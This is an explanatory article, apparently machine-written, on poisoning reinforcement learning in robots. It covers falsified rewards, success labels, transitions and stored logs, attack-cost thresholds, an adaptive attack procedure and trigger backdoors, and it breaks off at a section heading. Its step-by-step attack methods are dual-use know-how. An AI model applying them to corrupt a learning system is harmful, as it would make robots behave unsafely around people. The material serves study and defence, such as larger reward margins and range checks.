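# Reward, success-label and transition poisoning in reinforcement learning for robots

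## What is reinforcement learning on a robot, and which of its signals can be tampered with?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Engineers use it in robotics for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as handling unfamiliar objects or finding a way through a crowded building.

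The reward defines the task. The designers of a delivery robot reward some outcomes and penalize others, and the robot works out from experience how to act. A person who can change the reward, or change what the robot's actions appear to cause, can therefore change what the robot learns. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for corrupting the data or signals a system learns from.

### One loop, on one robot

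The example here is a wheeled robot that carries parcels along an office corridor where people are walking. Su, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning*, model a robot that has to reach a goal among pedestrians. They tested it only in simulation, but their model fits the corridor well enough to supply the details of this example.

At every time step the robot is in some state, meaning the facts about its situation that it can act on. In the model these include its distance to the goal, its own velocity and heading, and the relative position and velocity of each pedestrian. The robot then takes an action, here a velocity in two directions. It rolls forward, someone steps aside, and a new state follows. A transition is a record of the state, the action and the state that followed. Because people are unpredictable, the same action in the same state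 can lead to different next states, and the transition dynamics are the probabilities of those next states.

Each step also brings a reward. In the model of Su and colleagues, the robot gets 2 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for hitting a pedestrian. If it comes within 0.2 metres of someone without touching them, it gets the distance minus 0.2, so passing at 0.1 metres gives a reward of −0.1. Every other step gives 0. Many robot tasks are simpler and have only a success label at the end of each attempt, often just yes or no, that records whether the robot did the job. The software then computes the reward from that label. For the delivery robot, the label might come from the recipient's tap on a screen.

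The policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, usually a neural network in modern systems. The standard objective, as given in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 2 ten steps ahead counts for 2 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.20. States, actions, dynamics, rewards and the discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

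The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Suppose the robot is behind someone who is blocking half the corridor. It can squeeze past at 0.1 metres and reach the office ten steps later, or wait one step for the gap to widen and arrive eleven steps later. Squeezing past is worth −0.10 + 1.20 = 1.10, and waiting is worth 2 × 0.95¹¹, about 1.14. Waiting is therefore better by 0.04. This difference in Q-value between the best action and a competing one is called the margin. If someone removes the 0.10 penalty for squeezing past from the robot's data, the value of squeezing past rises to 1.20 and it becomes the better choice.

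The robot does not know these values when it starts. It estimates them, and one classic method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. Two quantities in the bracket, r and s′, come from the corridor, and the rest comes from the robot's own earlier estimates. A false value for either r or s′ directly affects the Q-value, and the error spreads because the estimate for one state feeds the estimates for the states that lead to it. For example, after enough attempts, an undeserved reward at an office door will raise the value of the whole approach to that door.

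To discover anything new, the robot must sometimes try actions that its current estimates do not favour. This is called exploration, and the simplest method is to pick a random action with a small probability ε. Robots with continuous actions, like the velocities above, usually learn with an actor-critic method. One network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and training pushes a second network, the actor, towards actions with high estimated Q-values. The actor is the policy, so errors in the critic's estimates affect how the robot behaves.

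### Learning while acting, and learning from a log

In online learning, the robot gathers its own experience as it learns by repeatedly acting, observing the result and updating. In offline learning, the algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset of past transitions and rewards, without trying any actions itself.

Neither trial and error nor offline learning suits a physical robot very well on its own. An untrained robot that explores a corridor full of people will run into some of them, and it needs many attempts to become competent. *WorldSample* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, identifies the burden of physical trial and error as the main obstacle and describes methods that reduce it by mixing stored data and human interventions with the robot's own attempts. Offline learning avoids the collisions, but the learned policy may end up in situations that the stored data barely cover,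 a problem Schoellig and colleagues call distribution shift. Pedestrians make this worse because no log covers everything people do in corridors.

The usual compromise is to train the robot first on stored data or in a simulator, then let it keep learning where it works. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024) did this in *SELFI* with a real robot that navigates around people indoors by camera. Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025), in *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, present a navigation model that keeps learning from its own driving where it is deployed. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, compare design choices for this approach across more than 100 training runs on three physical platforms.

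Data also pass in both directions between the two modes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of learning systems that interact with people, describes a cycle in which a system learns online during a deployment, its developers analyse the logged data afterwards, and they redeploy an improved version. A false label logged during one of the delivery robot's deployments could therefore still affect its policy in the next.

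### Where a false signal can enter

In the simplest attack in the literature, the attacker sits between the environment and the learner and changes the reward. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the environment produces a reward r, the attacker adds a quantity δ, and the learner receives r + δ, which replaces r in the update rule above. To do this on the delivery robot, an attacker would need access to the program that computes the reward or to the link that carries it.

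An attacker can falsify the **success label** without changing any reward value directly. If a failed delivery is labeled a success, an untampered reward program will reward the failure, and where the label is the only source of reward, it determines the reward for the whole attempt. The attacker may not need to break into a computer either. Zhang and colleagues note that many learning systems draw their rewards from user feedback. In their example, a chatbot greets a user politely and gets a deliberately angry reply, which its software decodes as a negative reward. Similarly, a recipient can give a delivery robot a false success label by tapping "received" for a parcel that never came.

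An attacker can corrupt the **transition**, the record of what each action did, without falsifying any reward. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) lists several ways to do this: altering a setting that controls the dynamics of the training environment, replacing the dynamics with false ones, or changing the states that the learner observes. An attacker can also tamper with the action on its way to the motors. If the robot commands "left" and the wheels go right, the log pairs "left" with the results of going right. The reward is correct for what physically happened, but the learner credits it to the wrong action.

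Rewards, labels and transitions are all stored in a log, where someone can edit them later. An attacker who tampers during the interaction must decide on each change before knowing what will happen next, while one with access to the log can read whole attempts first and pick the entries that matter. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, call these inner-loop and outer-loop attacks, and note that outer-loop attacks often require malware with direct access to the training machine's memory.

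When a robot trains in simulation, the simulator's makers can tamper with some of the data it learns from. Many simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, take in an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code computes the reward separately. A malicious simulator can therefore corrupt states and transitions but may have no way to read or change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues study this situation.

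All of these attacks target learning, and their effects persist in the policy after the tampering stops. A test-time attack, also called an evasion attack, fools a finished policy without changing it. It alters only what the robot perceives at that moment, for instance with a sticker that its camera misreads.

A robot can also misbehave without an attacker, by exploiting a poorly designed reward. If the delivery robot earns reward each time its parcel tray opens, it may learn to open and close the tray all day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), excludes design flaws of this kind from its taxonomy of attacks. A better reward formula would fix the tray problem, but it would not protect against someone who falsifies the formula's inputs.

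### Attackers by goal, knowledge and budget

NIST sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Researchers who study attacks on reinforcement learning use much the same scheme, but also set a limit on how much tampering the attacker can do.

The least demanding goal is to lower the learner's total reward. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers attackers who want this and do not care how the learner fails. A more ambitious attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular behaviour, called the target policy. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the attacker may care about only a few states. For example, an attacker might want the delivery robot to stop outside one particular office and not care what it does elsewhere. The attack succeeds when, in each state the attacker cares about, the highest estimated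 Q-value among the desired actions exceeds the highest among all other actions.

The third goal is to plant a backdoor, or trojan, which is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger could be a patch of a certain colour on the wall. Rathbun and colleagues require the policy to take the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears, and otherwise to earn about as much reward as an unpoisoned policy would. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of data both in training and in use, since the attacker has to plant the trigger and later show it.

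Attackers also differ in what they know. Zhang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the environment and the learning algorithm and sees the learner's current Q-values at every step, with only future chance events hidden. Few passers-by would know this much, but NIST explains that such assumptions serve to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which is mainly about learning from human preferences, cites work on attackers who do not know the transition dynamics and have to learn how to attack by observing the interaction. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the type of network but not its parameters.

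Papers measure the attack budget in different ways. Zhang and colleagues limit the change δ at each step to at most Δ in either direction. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the total change. Their attacker has full knowledge, faces an offline learner, and alters the reward function as little as possible while making the target policy beat every alternative by a set amount. Others limit the share of the data that the attacker can corrupt, such as the fraction of time steps with a false reward or, for backdoors, the fraction of states that contain the trigger.

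Suppose a delivery takes 200 steps. An attacker who turns one failure into a success adds 2 to the reward on a single step, which is 0.5% of the data. An attacker who adds 0.01 to the reward on every step also adds 2 in total, but changes all of the data. A cap on the reward change per step would block the first attack but not the second, and a cap on the share of corrupted steps would do the reverse. The per-step change needed to force a target policy depends mainly on the margins.

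## How much reward tampering forces a learner into a chosen behaviour?

A robot that has learned to wait behind a person in a corridor will push past instead if false rewards lift the estimated value of pushing past above that of waiting. The size of the false rewards needed can be calculated exactly for a few simple tasks, and upper and lower limits have been proven for many others.

Zhang and colleagues proved such limits for the attacker described above, who can change each of a Q-learning agent's rewards by up to Δ. They assume a finite number of states and actions, so the learner can keep a table with one Q-value for each state-action pair. They measure an attack by the number of steps on which the learner's table does not yet produce the target policy. An attack is feasible if the expected number of such steps is finite, which means the learner eventually adopts the target policy and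 keeps it.

### How far false rewards can move a Q-value

If the attacker adds Δ to every reward, each Q-value rises by the discounted sum of Δ over successive steps, Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9. Subtracting Δ from every reward lowers each Q-value by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues proved that no other pattern of tampering can move the estimates further than this in the long run. If Q* is the true Q-value and Qₜ is the learner's estimate at step t, then from some step onwards, with probability 1,

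Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Qₜ(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

The standard proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the rewards for a given action follow a fixed pattern, so it does not cover an attacker who can change the tampering at any moment. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the attacked learner with an imaginary one that starts with the same Q-table and goes through the same states and actions, but always receives the true reward plus Δ. At each update, the imaginary learner's reward and its estimate of what follows are at least as high as the attacked learner's, so its Q-values never fall below the attacked learner's. Its rewards do follow a fixed pattern, so the standard proof applies and its Q-values settle at Q* + Δ/(1 − γ). This is the upper limit on the attacked learner's long-run Q-values, and the same comparison with a learner that always receives the true reward minus Δ gives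 the lower limit.

The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The estimates eventually end up inside the band, but the proof does not bound how long this takes, so a robot that trains for only a few hundred attempts may stop before then.

### Three thresholds

An attacker who wants to reverse a choice has to close the gap between two Q-values. At best, the tampering lowers the better action by Δ/(1 − γ) and raises its rival by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If that is less than the margin, the better action stays ahead. Applying this to the state with the smallest margin gives the first threshold:

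Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest margin in any state) / 2

If Δ is below Δ₁, the learner eventually settles on the best policy despite the attack.

An attacker with a particular target policy has to win in every state that the policy covers, so the hardest of these states decides the matter. Call the shortfall of the target policy in a state the difference between the Q-value of the best action there and that of the best action the attacker would accept. Then

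Δ₂ = (1 − γ) × (largest shortfall in any state) / 2

Below Δ₂ the attacker cannot enforce the target policy, but the learner may still end up with a suboptimal one, because the tampering may have reversed some of the choices that are easier to change.

The third threshold guarantees success for the attacker:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × (largest shortfall in any state) / 2

Zhang and colleagues proved this by constructing the attack. The attacker first chooses the Q-table that the learner should end up with. In each state that matters, the attacker adds Δ/(1 + γ) to the true Q-value of every wanted action and subtracts the same amount from that of every unwanted action. The attacker then calculates the rewards that would produce this table. The reward for an action equals its Q-value minus γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state. The Q-value changes by at most Δ/(1 + γ) and the next-state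 term by at most γΔ/(1 + γ), so no reward changes by more than the attack's cap of Δ. The wanted actions have the highest Q-values when 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the largest shortfall, which is the same as Δ exceeding Δ₃.

In this fixed attack, the change to the reward depends only on the state and the action, so the attacker never needs to see what the learner has learned. Δ₂ and Δ₃ use the same shortfall, so Δ₃/Δ₂ is always (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 when γ is 0.9.

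### Yield or push past

The simplest version of the corridor has one state, in which a person is in the robot's way, and the robot soon returns to that state whatever it does. Yielding to the person gives a reward of 1.0, pushing past gives 0.6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The best policy is to yield every time, which is worth 1.0/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Pushing past once and yielding from then on is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, which is 0.4 less. With only one state and one alternative, 0.4 is both the smallest margin and the largest shortfall, so Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.1 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.02 and Δ₃ = 1.9 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.38. An attacker who can change each reward by less than 0.02 will fail, and one who can change it by more than 0.38 can succeed.

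The attacker needs much less than 0.38, though. If the attacker adds 0.21 to the reward for pushing past and subtracts 0.21 from the reward for yielding, the robot receives 0.81 for pushing past and 0.79 for yielding. Both actions lead back to the same state, so future rewards are the same either way, and the robot learns to push past. Raising the first reward and lowering the second by just over 0.2 each is enough.

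In this example, no attack that changes each reward by less than 0.2 can make the learner settle on pushing past, even if the attack reacts to the learner. If the attack can change each reward by at most Δ, the reward for pushing past is at most 0.6 + Δ, so if pushing past remains the learner's top choice, its Q-value cannot stay above (0.6 + Δ)/(1 − γ). The reward for yielding is at least 1.0 − Δ, so yielding will overtake unless the Q-value of pushing past is at least (1.0 − Δ)/(1 − γ). Both conditions can hold only if Δ is 0.2 or more.

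The amount of tampering needed is therefore ten times the threshold for guaranteed safety and about half the threshold for guaranteed success. The safety threshold is too low here because it assumes the worst-case change in both Q-values at once. The value of yielding falls by the full Δ/(1 − γ) only if the attacker subtracts Δ at every step, and the value of pushing past rises by that much only if the attacker adds Δ at every step. The attacker cannot do both in a task where the two actions share the same future.

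The success threshold is too high for a different reason. The constructed attack splits its change very unevenly between the two rewards. At Δ = 0.38, it adds 0.38 to the reward for pushing past and subtracts only 0.02 from the reward for yielding, which together make up the 0.4 that the attacker needs. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) had already analysed fixed attacks on Q-learning. It described a "robust region" of false rewards within which the attacker can never obtain the target policy, and conditions under which the attacker does obtain it. Zhang and colleagues note that this earlier approach finds the fixed attack with the smallest possible cap. In the corridor, it would give the even split of 0.2 each way.

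An even split keeps each change small, but the attacker still has to add 0.2 on almost every step once the robot has learned to push past. The attacker could instead leave the reward for pushing past alone and cut the reward for yielding by just over 0.4. This needs twice the cap, but the attacker changes the reward only when the robot yields. If the robot picks a random action on 10% of steps, it yields on about 5% of them, and the average change is about 0.02 per step. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers of this kind, whose total tampering can grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

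### What a longer horizon does

The learner's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99. In the corridor example, the thresholds change a great deal with γ, but the margin stays at 0.4 because the two actions differ only in their immediate reward.

| γ | Safe below (Δ₁ = Δ₂) | Change that actually reverses the choice | Guaranteed to work above (Δ₃) |
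|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.398 |

When γ is 0, the learner optimizes only the next reward, and all the thresholds are equal. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the certified range to a tenth, although it makes the robot in this example no easier to attack.

In other tasks the extra danger is real. Suppose the robot comes to a fork, picks one of two corridors and then drives along it indefinitely with no further choices to make. Turning left has a Q-value 0.4 higher than turning right, and γ is 0.9. The attacker can add Δ to the reward on every step after a right turn and subtract Δ on every step after a left turn. This raises the Q-value of turning right by 10Δ and lowers that of turning left by 10Δ, so a cap just above 0.02 is enough to reverse the choice. The safety threshold is exact in this case.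 With γ at 0.99 and the same margin, a cap just above 0.002 is enough, because the changes add up over about a hundred steps instead of ten.

How much tampering a task can withstand therefore depends on how long the consequences of the two actions stay separate, as well as on the margin and γ. If both actions soon lead to the same situation, the attacker has only a few steps in which tampering can affect the comparison between them.

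### Attackers who watch the learner

A fixed attack with a large enough cap eventually succeeds, but it can take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five states, where the agent can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and the goal at the right end gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the agent to move left from the left-most state, into the wall.

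False rewards in the left-most state can affect the learner only once it visits that state. Everywhere else it is learning to move right, so it gets there only through a run of random moves to the left. In the experiments, the learner explores on 10% of steps, so it moves left with a probability of about 5% and right with a probability of about 95%. Each extra state in the row then multiplies the expected time to get there by roughly 19. In general, the time a fixed attack needs can grow exponentially with the number of states.

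An attacker who can see the learner's Q-table does not have to wait. Zhang and colleagues call their method the Fast Adaptive Attack, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker lists the states that matter and sorts them by distance from the starting point, with the farthest first.
2. For the first state on the list, the attacker temporarily rewards whatever moves lead there. In the row of states, the agent would be paid for moving left.
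3. When the agent arrives, the attacker teaches it the wanted action. If the agent takes that action, the attacker adds just enough reward to lift its Q-value above the others. If the agent takes a different one, the attacker subtracts enough to push that action's Q-value below the wanted one.
4. The attacker moves on to the next state on the list, and leaves the lessons already taught in place.

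Teaching the agent the chosen action in one state takes at most |A|/(1 − ε) visits to that state on average, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is the share of random exploration. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the bound is just over two visits. The order in which the attacker teaches the states matters. If the attacker first taught the agent to move right in the state next to the left-most one, the agent would hardly ever reach the left-most state.

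The time this attack needs grows polynomially with the number of states, for instance with its square, only under two conditions. One is that the attacker targets only a few states. The upper bound that Zhang and colleagues prove contains the factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ, where k is the number of target states, because the agent may have to act at random to get past the states it has already been taught. With two actions and ε at 0.1, each additional target state multiplies this factor by 20. The time stays polynomial if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. The paper proves this for grid worlds, which are simulated floor plans made of squares.

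The other condition is a cap large enough for the attacker to make each correction in full. In the row of states, this takes a cap of 1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal. The cap needed also depends on the learning rate α, because the attacker has to divide the wanted change in the Q-value by α. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.9, so high that a single reward replaced almost all of the old estimate. At 0.1, the same correction would need a false reward nine times as large. A lower learning rate therefore makes this attack harder, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

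### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. For the row of five states, with γ at 0.9, they calculated Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0.0069 and Δ₃ = 0.132, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.14. They ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps. The fixed attack, with a cap of 0.2, left the learner off the target policy for 9,430 steps on average, compared with about 30 steps for the adaptive attack, with a cap of 1.

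An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to look for better attacks. In one test, the attacking program observed the learner's state, action, reward and Q-table, chose how to change the reward, and was rewarded for bringing the Q-table closer to the attacker's target. When it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and improved on it, it forced the learner into the target policy in 13 steps, with each reward change capped at 1.

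The adaptive attacks needed a large cap to reach this speed, and at a cap of 0.1 they did no better than the fixed ones. Every attack that Zhang and colleagues tried at 0.1 still succeeded, even though 0.1 is below Δ₃, and they conclude that their thresholds are not tight. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the corridor calculation above, because they kept the learning rate constant, while their theorems assume that it shrinks.

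They then varied the length of the row from 3 to 12 states, with a cap of 2. The best fixed attack's time grew exponentially with the number of states, while the adaptive attacks' time grew in proportion to it. The adaptive attacks were faster than the proof guarantees.

On a 10 by 10 grid, the attack found by reinforcement learning from scratch never managed to teach all the target actions. Zhang and colleagues think it did not explore well enough to find the few states that mattered. The handmade attack succeeded. On one of the two target policies it took about 1,000 steps, and an improved version that used it as a starting point took about 500.

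Zhang and colleagues also replaced the table with a neural network that balanced a simulated pole on a cart. The attacker only wanted to ruin the network's performance, and the learned attack did this much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers let only the network's last layer continue learning, so this is a small first step beyond tables.

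### Editing a stored log

An attacker who can edit a stored log has an easier job than one who tampers during the interaction. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, worked out the best attack for this case. The learner they attack uses the log to estimate the average reward for each action in each state and how often each next state follows, and calculates the best policy for this estimated environment.

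The attacker knows the log and the learner's method, and may change any reward but nothing else. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the stored rewards that meets one condition. In the environment the learner estimates, the target action must beat every other action in every state by a margin the attacker chooses. This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can find the smallest such change.

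Reward tampering can force any target policy, provided the log contains every action in every state at least once. Otherwise, the learner would have no estimate to corrupt for the missing actions. Ma and colleagues prove this by constructing the rewards. Let g be the chosen gap in Q-value between the target action and the others. If every target action has a reward of (1 − γ)g and every other action has a reward of −γg, then the target actions all have a Q-value of g and the others have a Q-value of 0. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extends the question to attackers who can also change the transitions.

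The amount of tampering needed again depends on the margin. Ma and colleagues show that if the attacker keeps the largest single change as small as possible, this change lies between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the sum of the largest shortfall and the chosen gap. When the gap is very small, these limits match Δ₂ and Δ₃. The attacker can calculate the limits from the clean log and so estimate the required change in advance.

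An attacker can keep the sum of all changes small by targeting rare actions. Suppose the corridor robot's log contains 1,000 records of yielding, each with a reward of 1.0, and 10 records of pushing past, each with a reward of 0.6. To make pushing past look better than yielding, the attacker could take a little over 0.4 off each yielding record, for a total of about 400, or add a little over 0.4 to each pushing-past record, for a total of about 4. Because the learner averages the rewards, the attacker could also add the whole 4 to a single record, but a simple check on the range of rewards would find the resulting 4.6.

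Ma and colleagues tested the method in four simulations:

* In a task with two states, staying put paid 1 and moving paid 0. The attack swapped the two rewards, and the learner then moved every time.
* In a grid world, some squares carried a penalty of 10, and the attacker wanted the agent to take a route through them. Spread over many rewards, the changes had a combined size of 2.64, against 21.61 for the original rewards (both figures are the square root of the sum of squares).
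* In a second grid world with two exits, the attacker made the agent walk to the farther one. This took changes to only 12 of 124 rewards when the attacker minimised the total change.
* In a simulated vehicle, the log held 400 records, and the attacker wanted the vehicle to stop at a different place. When the attacker minimised the total change, 10 altered rewards were enough. They added up to 5.44, against a total of about 2,089 for the rewards in the log.

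In the first grid world, the attacker could also succeed by changing only one reward, adding 3.27 for one of the actions available at the exit. The agent stays at the exit forever once it gets there, so it can collect the extra reward repeatedly. Reaching the exit sooner then became so valuable that the agent took the shorter route despite two penalties of 10. A small change can therefore be enough when the robot can collect the altered reward many times.

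The vehicle is the closest of these examples to a robot, though a very simple one. Its state consists of two position and two velocity values, and its motion follows linear equations with a little random noise. The learner is a linear quadratic regulator, a controller that uses a linear formula to calculate the force to apply from the current state. The attacker can force only behaviour that would be optimal for some cost function of the form the controller uses. Here the attack moved the stopping point by shifting the controller's constant term, and barely changed its response to changes in position and velocity.

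### Large margins as protection

Based on their thresholds, Zhang and colleagues advise designing rewards that leave a large gap between the best actions and the others. For the delivery robot introduced earlier, the margin between waiting and squeezing past was 0.04. With γ at 0.95, the certified limit for an attacker who wants the robot to squeeze past in that state is 0.05 × 0.04 / 2 = 0.001 per step. If the designers raise the penalty for squeezing past from 0.10 to 0.50, the margin grows to 0.44 and the limit to 0.011.

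Scaling up every reward helps against an attacker who can change rewards only by a fixed amount. It is less useful if the attacker can make larger changes when the rewards are larger. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every margin by ten, but it also multiplies by ten the reward an attacker adds by recording a failed delivery as a success. With the delivery robot's original rewards, such a false label adds 2 at a single step, which is 50 times the margin between waiting and squeezing past.

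Tasks that give reward only at the end tend to have small margins. If the delivery robot receives a reward of 2 on arrival and nothing else, a one-step delay ten steps before the goal lowers its discounted return by about 0.06 when γ is 0.95 and about 0.018 when γ is 0.99. Designers often want a long horizon so that the robot will plan ahead, but raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the certified limit from about 0.0015 to about 0.00009, because it reduces both the margin and the factor (1 − γ).

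For a robot with continuous movements, the smallest margin in any state is close to zero, because steering very slightly left is nearly always almost as good as going straight. Δ₁ is then also close to zero and offers no useful guarantee. An attacker gains little from such small errors, so it makes more sense for designers to identify the harmful actions and ensure that the margins against those are large.

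To check the margins, designers need the true Q-values, and calculating these requires knowing how the environment responds to every action. That is possible for a row of five states. For a robot that navigates by camera among people, designers would have to rely on estimates, and the thresholds would no longer prove safety.

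## Which tasks are too costly to poison?

The thresholds in the previous section limit the size of each false reward, but not how long the tampering lasts. An attacker who has to alter the reward in nearly every episode needs lasting access to the robot and leaves many traces in its logs. An attacker who can taper off needs much less access. Whether tapering off is possible depends on the task, and researchers have proved when it is possible for some classes of task.

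### Paying only for the alternatives

In the corridor example, now with one encounter per episode, the robot gets a reward of 1.0 for yielding and 0.6 for pushing past, and the attacker wants it to push past. The even split shifts each reward by 0.21. The attacker has to tamper with every episode, and the changes total 2,100 over 10,000 episodes.

Suppose the attacker instead subtracts 0.5 only when the robot yields. The robot then receives 0.5 for yielding and 0.6 for pushing past. If it yields in 100 of 10,000 episodes, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 50 and leaves the other 9,900 episodes untouched.

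How often the robot tries yielding depends on its learning algorithm. A learner's regret is the total reward it has lost compared with following the best policy from the start, and a no-regret learner's average regret per episode tends to zero. Under attack, the learner is in effect minimising regret on the false rewards, and each yield adds 0.1 to that regret. When its regret is R, it has yielded about 10R times and the attacker has spent about 5R.

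Many algorithms have regret that grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of episodes. At that rate, a robot that yields 100 times in 10,000 episodes will yield about 1,000 times in a million. The attacker's total cost grows sublinearly, rising from 50 to 500 while the cost per episode falls from 0.005 to 0.0005.

A larger penalty can reduce the total change an attacker makes to the rewards. A penalty of 0.5 makes yielding look 0.1 worse than the alternative, while a penalty of 0.8 makes it look 0.4 worse. For the same regret R, the larger penalty means the robot yields 2.5R times instead of 10R, and the attacker changes rewards by a total of 2R instead of 5R. An attacker who wants to keep the total low will therefore prefer a few large changes, which a check on individual rewards is more likely to catch.

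The attack cost grows sublinearly with the number of episodes only if the learner gradually stops exploring. For the robot that always explores on 10% of its attempts, and so yields at least about 5% of the time, the cost is about 250 over 10,000 episodes and grows linearly.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, analysed attacks on learners that minimise regret and derived bounds on the attack cost. They concluded that an attacker can easily teach any target policy under mild conditions. Importantly, their analysis places no limit on the size of false rewards.

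### When rewards have a fixed range

A success label usually becomes a reward of 0 or 1, and a program that accepts only those values will reject a reward of −5. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks with and without such a limit. The attacker can change the reward, replace the action, or do both. It intervenes only when the learner departs from the target policy, to keep the total amount of tampering sublinear.

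They proved that if all rewards, true and false, must lie between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which an attacker cannot succeed by changing rewards alone. Their example has two states, pictured here as rooms A and B. In each room, the robot can stay or cross to the other, and an episode lasts two steps. The robot earns a reward of 0.25 for staying in room A, 0.6 for staying in room B, and 1 for crossing in either direction. The attacker wants the robot to stay in whichever room it is in.

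A robot that starts in room A and stays there for both steps earns 0.5. If it crosses to room B and then stays, the attacker can cut the reward for crossing from 1 to 0, but no lower. The attacker cannot change the 0.6 the robot earns for staying in room B, because staying there is part of the target policy. Crossing therefore earns at least 0.6 in total, so the robot will prefer it to staying in room A. If the attacker could report a reward of −0.2 for crossing, the total would drop to 0.4 and the attack on this choice would work.

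Changing only the actions fails in the same example. When the robot tries to cross, the attacker can let it cross, for a total reward of 1.6, or make it stay, for a reward of 0.5. If the attacker makes it stay, crossing looks exactly as good as staying, so the target policy never looks strictly better. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies attackers who change only actions, reports a similar restriction. Its guarantee covers only some target policies, and for others the attack may fail or its cost may become linear.

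In the bounded setting of Rangi and colleagues, an attacker who controls both rewards and actions can always succeed. Whenever the robot departs from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. In room A, an attempt to cross then seems to earn no reward and leave the robot where it was, so the two steps are worth at most 0.25, compared with 0.5 for staying. The attacker does not need to know anything about the task's rewards or dynamics. Against a learner whose regret grows with √T, the number of swapped actions and the total change in rewards both grow with √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

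No attack can succeed against every learner if its total tampering grows more slowly than √T. Rangi and colleagues point to an existing robust algorithm whose regret stays sublinear when tampering stays below that rate.

Two conditions limit how far this result applies to robots. The attacker has to intercept the motor commands as well as the reward, which takes far more access than giving a false success label. The proof also assumes that every action has an average reward above 0, and the bound on the attack's cost is inversely proportional to the smallest average reward that the target policy earns at any step. In a task that gives a reward only at the end, the reward is already 0 at nearly every step, so reporting 0 for an unwanted action does not make it look worse.

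If rewards have no fixed range, an attacker can force any target policy by changing rewards alone, again at a cost that grows with √T. The attacker does not know the task in advance but estimates the average rewards by watching. When the robot takes an unwanted action, the attacker reports a reward so low that no possible future rewards could make up for it.

These false rewards can be very large. In the delivery robot model, rewards range from −0.25 to 2. If a delivery takes 200 steps, this attack would report a reward of about −448 for an unwanted first step, because it assumes the largest possible difference in reward on each of the remaining 199 steps. An attacker who knows the task can use smaller penalties, but a simple check on the range of rewards would stop the general version.

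A fixed reward range does not protect every task, though. In the corridor task, cutting the reward for yielding from 1.0 to 0.5 stays within the range, and the attack works.

### Actions that share a feature

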